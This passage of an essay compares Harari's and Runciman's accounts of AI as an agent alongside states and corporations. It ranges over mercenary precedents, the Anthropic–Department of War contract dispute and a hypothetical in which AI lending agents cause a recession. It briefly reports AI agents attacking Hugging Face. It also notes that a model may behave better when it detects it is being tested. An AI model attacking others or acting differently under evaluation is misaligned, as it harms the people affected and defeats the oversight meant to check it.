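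These precedents don't contradict his claim that AI is the first *nonhuman* agent, because mercenaries and courtiers are human. But they undermine the next step of his argument. If AI is like a mercenary, people have a lot of experience dealing with something like it. Rulers have divided commands between rivals, put different people in charge of pay and gunpowder, and sent inspectors. Some of these methods have obvious equivalents for AI, such as not running an entire army on one company's model.

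Harari also told the Davos audience that "AI immigrants" would probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. This danger differs from the one Vortigern faced, because an AI that faithfully serves an American company while working in a French ministry hasn't rebelled against anyone. The French would have a problem with the company and the US government, the kind of problem Runciman writes about.

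### From "third" to "watch how they combine"

*Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, the New Yorker's review of Runciman's *The Handover*, argues that history couldn't reassure anyone about a murderous superintelligence, because it would be both bad and new. The review notes that the book at first seems about to offer such reassurance, since people have survived two kinds of artificial agent and can presumably survive another.

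Runciman writes that states and corporations "have the power to kill us all" and that nobody can say it will never happen. He says that if the world ends through war or the exhaustion of natural resources, states and corporations will have done it, not really us.

He is wise not to rely on humanity's survival so far, because surviving two kinds of artificial agent is very weak evidence that we would survive a third. If each new kind had an even chance of destroying humanity, people would still survive the first two a quarter of the time, and only in those cases would anyone be alive to look back on it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from short runs, puts the chance of failure after two successes at one in four, though nobody should take that number seriously as a forecast.

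Runciman could answer that the sample is much larger, with nearly two hundred states and many millions of companies. But hardly any of these could have killed everyone. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the oldest arsenal dates from 1945, so the relevant record covers a handful of states for about eighty years. Smith, who reviewed the book, calls nuclear war a peril that we have managed to live with. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The Soviet state may have survived that night because a person within it distrusted one of its machines. If it had automated Petrov's job, it would have had to rely on the machine.

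Many people did not survive their encounters with states and corporations, so humanity's history of living with them offers limited reassurance about AI. The Dutch East India Company, for example, killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands in 1621.

Runciman then argues that the relationships between AI and the older artificial agents "are the ones that will decide our fate". This doesn't follow from AI being the third nonhuman agent. If AI is an agent in its own right, it could also do harm that no state or corporation wants, as AI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A better reason for his conclusion is that states and corporations own nearly all the computers, money and weapons. An AI has to go through them to do anything large, and so does a person using an AI.

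A dispute in early 2026 fits his prediction that states and corporations would fight for control of the machines. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describes it in Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In June 2024, Anthropic signed a contract that let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for classified work, but not for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept the restrictions. That autumn, a senior official decided they were too burdensome. Anthropic refused to drop them, and the department, by then renamed the Department of War, cancelled the contract and labelled Claude a supply chain risk. Mounk points out that this label is usually for companies such as Huawei, which the Chinese state effectively controls.

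The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the department had a reasonable case for using another supplier, since an army can't let a supplier keep the power to shut off something it relies on. But he objects to the department trying to ruin a company for refusing to sell on its terms. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector, and asks who they will answer to. The 99 per cent is a guess, and probably too high for that date. But if he is even half right, disputes over software contracts like this one will become disputes about who commands the army.

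Runciman says that people will need to "pick sides" and ask which artificial agents give them the best chance of still being themselves. That choice can be awkward, as in the Anthropic case, where an unelected company was protecting Americans from surveillance by the government they had elected. It may be safer to keep governments and companies quarrelling, because Runciman's greatest fear is that states, corporations and AI will learn to cooperate and leave people out.

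The political philosopher Chris Bertram fears something close to this. Bertram (2026) writes in *Into the darkness?* that he doesn't know how real the threat to human survival is, but that even if humanity survives, AI may become a means of endless tyranny. Harari ranks the dangers differently. He said in London that fascism isn't the worst case, because "fascism is still human". That would be little comfort to someone who mainly fears the combination of state and machine, since a tyranny with automated police might be human only at the top.

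### Comparing states, corporations and AI

Lessons from states and corporations apply to AI to the extent that it resembles them in the ways that make an agent dangerous or safe. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists features that could make AI's effects unlike those of earlier automation, including its ability to automate cognitive work and spread globally. The table compares states, corporations and AI on five properties that matter for risk whether or not any of the three is an agent.

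| | States | Corporations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The EU took over three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law | Many boards meet only every month or two | The July agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in under a week |
| Copying | Very slow: the newest UN member joined in 2011 | A British company takes about a day to register, but years to staff and train | A copy takes minutes and has all the original's skills and faults |
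| Intelligibility | Officials can testify, but Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war took seven years | Staff and files can explain decisions, though Enron hid its debts for years | Nobody can read a decision off billions of numbers, but anyone with access can rerun it |
| Exposure to punishment | Low: mainly sanctions, defeat and nervous lenders | Higher: Arthur Andersen, with about 85,000 staff, collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002 | Nothing to fine or jail, but its developer can retrain it or switch it off |
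| Dependence on people | High: Britain's public sector employs about six million | High: Walmart employs about two million | Low for each task, but high for chips, power and repairs |

AI's speed is the strongest reason to doubt that Runciman's precedents apply to it. According to a New Yorker review excerpted on Slashdot, Runciman compares the state to a general AI and corporations to narrow ones, to which the state has granted limited autonomy. His history therefore includes one artificial agent, the state, that learned to control another, the corporation, but it learned slowly. The British Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the East India Company in 1773 and didn't take India away from it until 1858, after a rebellion. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face was fully under way four days after OpenAI approved the restart of its tests.

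Ordinary software has already harmed a company by acting at this speed. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The directors were legally in charge throughout, but they could hardly have met in time to stop it.

AI is easier to understand than its reputation suggests. A regulator could send a bank's model a thousand invented loan applications, changing only the postcode, and compare the answers. This would not work with a loan officer, who would be unwilling to review so many applications and would remember the earlier ones. The method works less well for AI agents that act over several days, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

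States are less immune to punishment than they seem. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Western governments borrow at rates set by the bond market, so investors can punish them, whereas Xi Jinping has partly brought market forces in China under his control. In 2022, investors responded to Liz Truss's unfunded tax cuts by selling British government debt, and she resigned as prime minister after about six weeks in office.

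Retraining can quickly change an AI's character, which a court can't do to a company by fining or otherwise punishing it. This advantage lasts only while someone can still access the system and wants to change it. The party with access is usually a corporation, which has its own reasons to leave a profitable model unchanged.

The differences in speed, copying and dependence on people make a bad AI system harder to contain than a bad company. This gives Harari a better argument for acting early than the claim that AI is the first nonhuman agent. But the differences also support Runciman, because one agent can acquire another's properties. For example, a bank that hands its lending to AI agents gains their speed while keeping its own legal rights.

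### AI lending across a whole country

Suppose a country's six biggest banks make nearly all of its loans to small firms, and all six now leave the decisions to AI agents that run on models from two foreign developers. The agents work well for three years. Refusals take seconds, losses fall, and the banks let most of their loan officers go.

Loans worth £100 billion fall due each year, and the banks normally renew 90 per cent of them. Then some poor economic figures come out. The banks' agents all read them in much the same way, and within an hour they cut the renewal rate to 70 per cent. If that lasts, firms will have to find another £20 billion over the year. Some can't, so they close and lay people off. The agents treat the closures as evidence that they were right to be cautious, and they cut again. Together they have started a recession by each protecting its own bank.

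Human bankers did something similar in 2008, when they stopped lending to one another and then to everyone else. Unlike in 2008, the banks here all act within an hour and rely on the same two sources of judgement.

Harari would watch how many decisions no person has judged, and whether anyone could still explain the system. At Davos he imagined a financial system, built by AIs, whose mathematics no human brain could understand, and asked how politicians could govern it. He would say that the agents cut the lending. But no court could punish them, so he would probably hold responsible the ministers and bankers who let the agents in when they could still have refused. He would keep people in charge of lending from the start and bar financial products that nobody understands. He acknowledges that a country that blocked American AI finance might have to cut itself off from the American financial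 system.

Runciman would watch who owned the two models and what the government wanted from them. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that as AI becomes embedded in finance and public administration, the firms behind the models take on governing roles that used to belong to public institutions. The government might also find the arrangement convenient. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of people involved in protests by truck drivers. If every bank relied on the two models, a less scrupulous government could deny its critics credit by pressuring two companies.

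He would hold the banks responsible, along with the state that licensed them. He warns in his introduction against letting such bodies "off the hook for the choices they make on our behalf". His remedy, according to the notice for his April 2024 lecture at the Technical University of Munich, *Digital Democracies lecture series hosts David Runciman* (2024), is to make the checks and balances societies have applied to governments and corporations relevant to AI, without abandoning human judgement. For lending, that might mean limiting how many banks can rely on one developer and letting the central bank order banks to keep renewing loans.

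The two remedies would prevent different harms. Suppose the banks receive a million applications a year and Harari's rule requires a person to spend 20 minutes on each. That would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 200 full-time staff, which six big banks could easily afford. A firm with an unusual but sound business would have a much better chance of finding someone to listen. But the reviewers might well approve every refusal on that Monday, because each looks sensible given the figures. The refusals together cause the recession, and reviewers reading one file at a time would not see that.

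A central bank with the powers Runciman describes could see the pattern and stop it if it could act within hours. The bank would not help the owner of the unusual business, who would still have to argue with software. Giving it these powers would also give the state more power over credit, which Runciman has reason to dislike.

### Agency or capability?

If Harari and Runciman swapped concepts of agency, each would keep at least one of his worries. Harari would still fear a machine far cleverer than people, even if he came to believe that corporations make decisions. Runciman would still fear a government with powerful computers if he came to believe that only people and AI make decisions, but he would have to describe that government as a group of people with a dangerous tool.

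Their disagreement about urgency is therefore mainly about how capable AI will become, how quickly, and whether very capable systems would escape control. It has little to do with the word "agent". How capable AI becomes is also a separate question from whether it would escape control. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he nevertheless calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Harari, who has used aliens to stress the danger of AI, would presumably agree with Kaplan about its capability but not about the risk.

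People can also reach Runciman's conclusion without believing in artificial agents. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that the writer Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program". On that view, the only danger comes from whoever owns or uses the program. The historian Jill Lepore is most worried by the people who wield AI, according to Hedges's interview *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi complain that sweeping predictions about how AI will transform society are more likely to mislead smart people than to guide public action. Doctorow's description is hard to reconcile with what the agents did in July 2026, but Lepore's worry doesn't depend on his description.

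People who believe AI is new don't have to accept Harari's remedy either. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay Bruce Schneier posted in August, opens by claiming that AI is the first thing to let people do cognitive work outside their bodies at scale. It then calls for strong antitrust enforcement, adequate taxes on profits, and a duty for corporations to look after more people than their majority shareholders. Runciman could support these measures, though he would probably say that governments and companies did cognitive work outside anyone's body long before AI.

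The concept of agency matters most for deciding whom to blame. Anyone who agrees with Harari that a corporation's decisions are its executives' decisions should want to punish the executives. Someone who thinks the corporation itself decides should want to punish it too, and to change how it reaches decisions, since replacing the executives may not help. The same choice arises with AI. A regulator should ask what the banks told the lending agents to do and, if they are agents rather than tools, also study what they do without instructions.

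Harari's fears depend more than Runciman's on AI becoming more capable. If AI stopped improving now, Harari would have much less to fear, because he is content to use the systems we already have. Runciman's fears would not shrink much, because today's systems may already be good enough for a government that wants to watch everyone.
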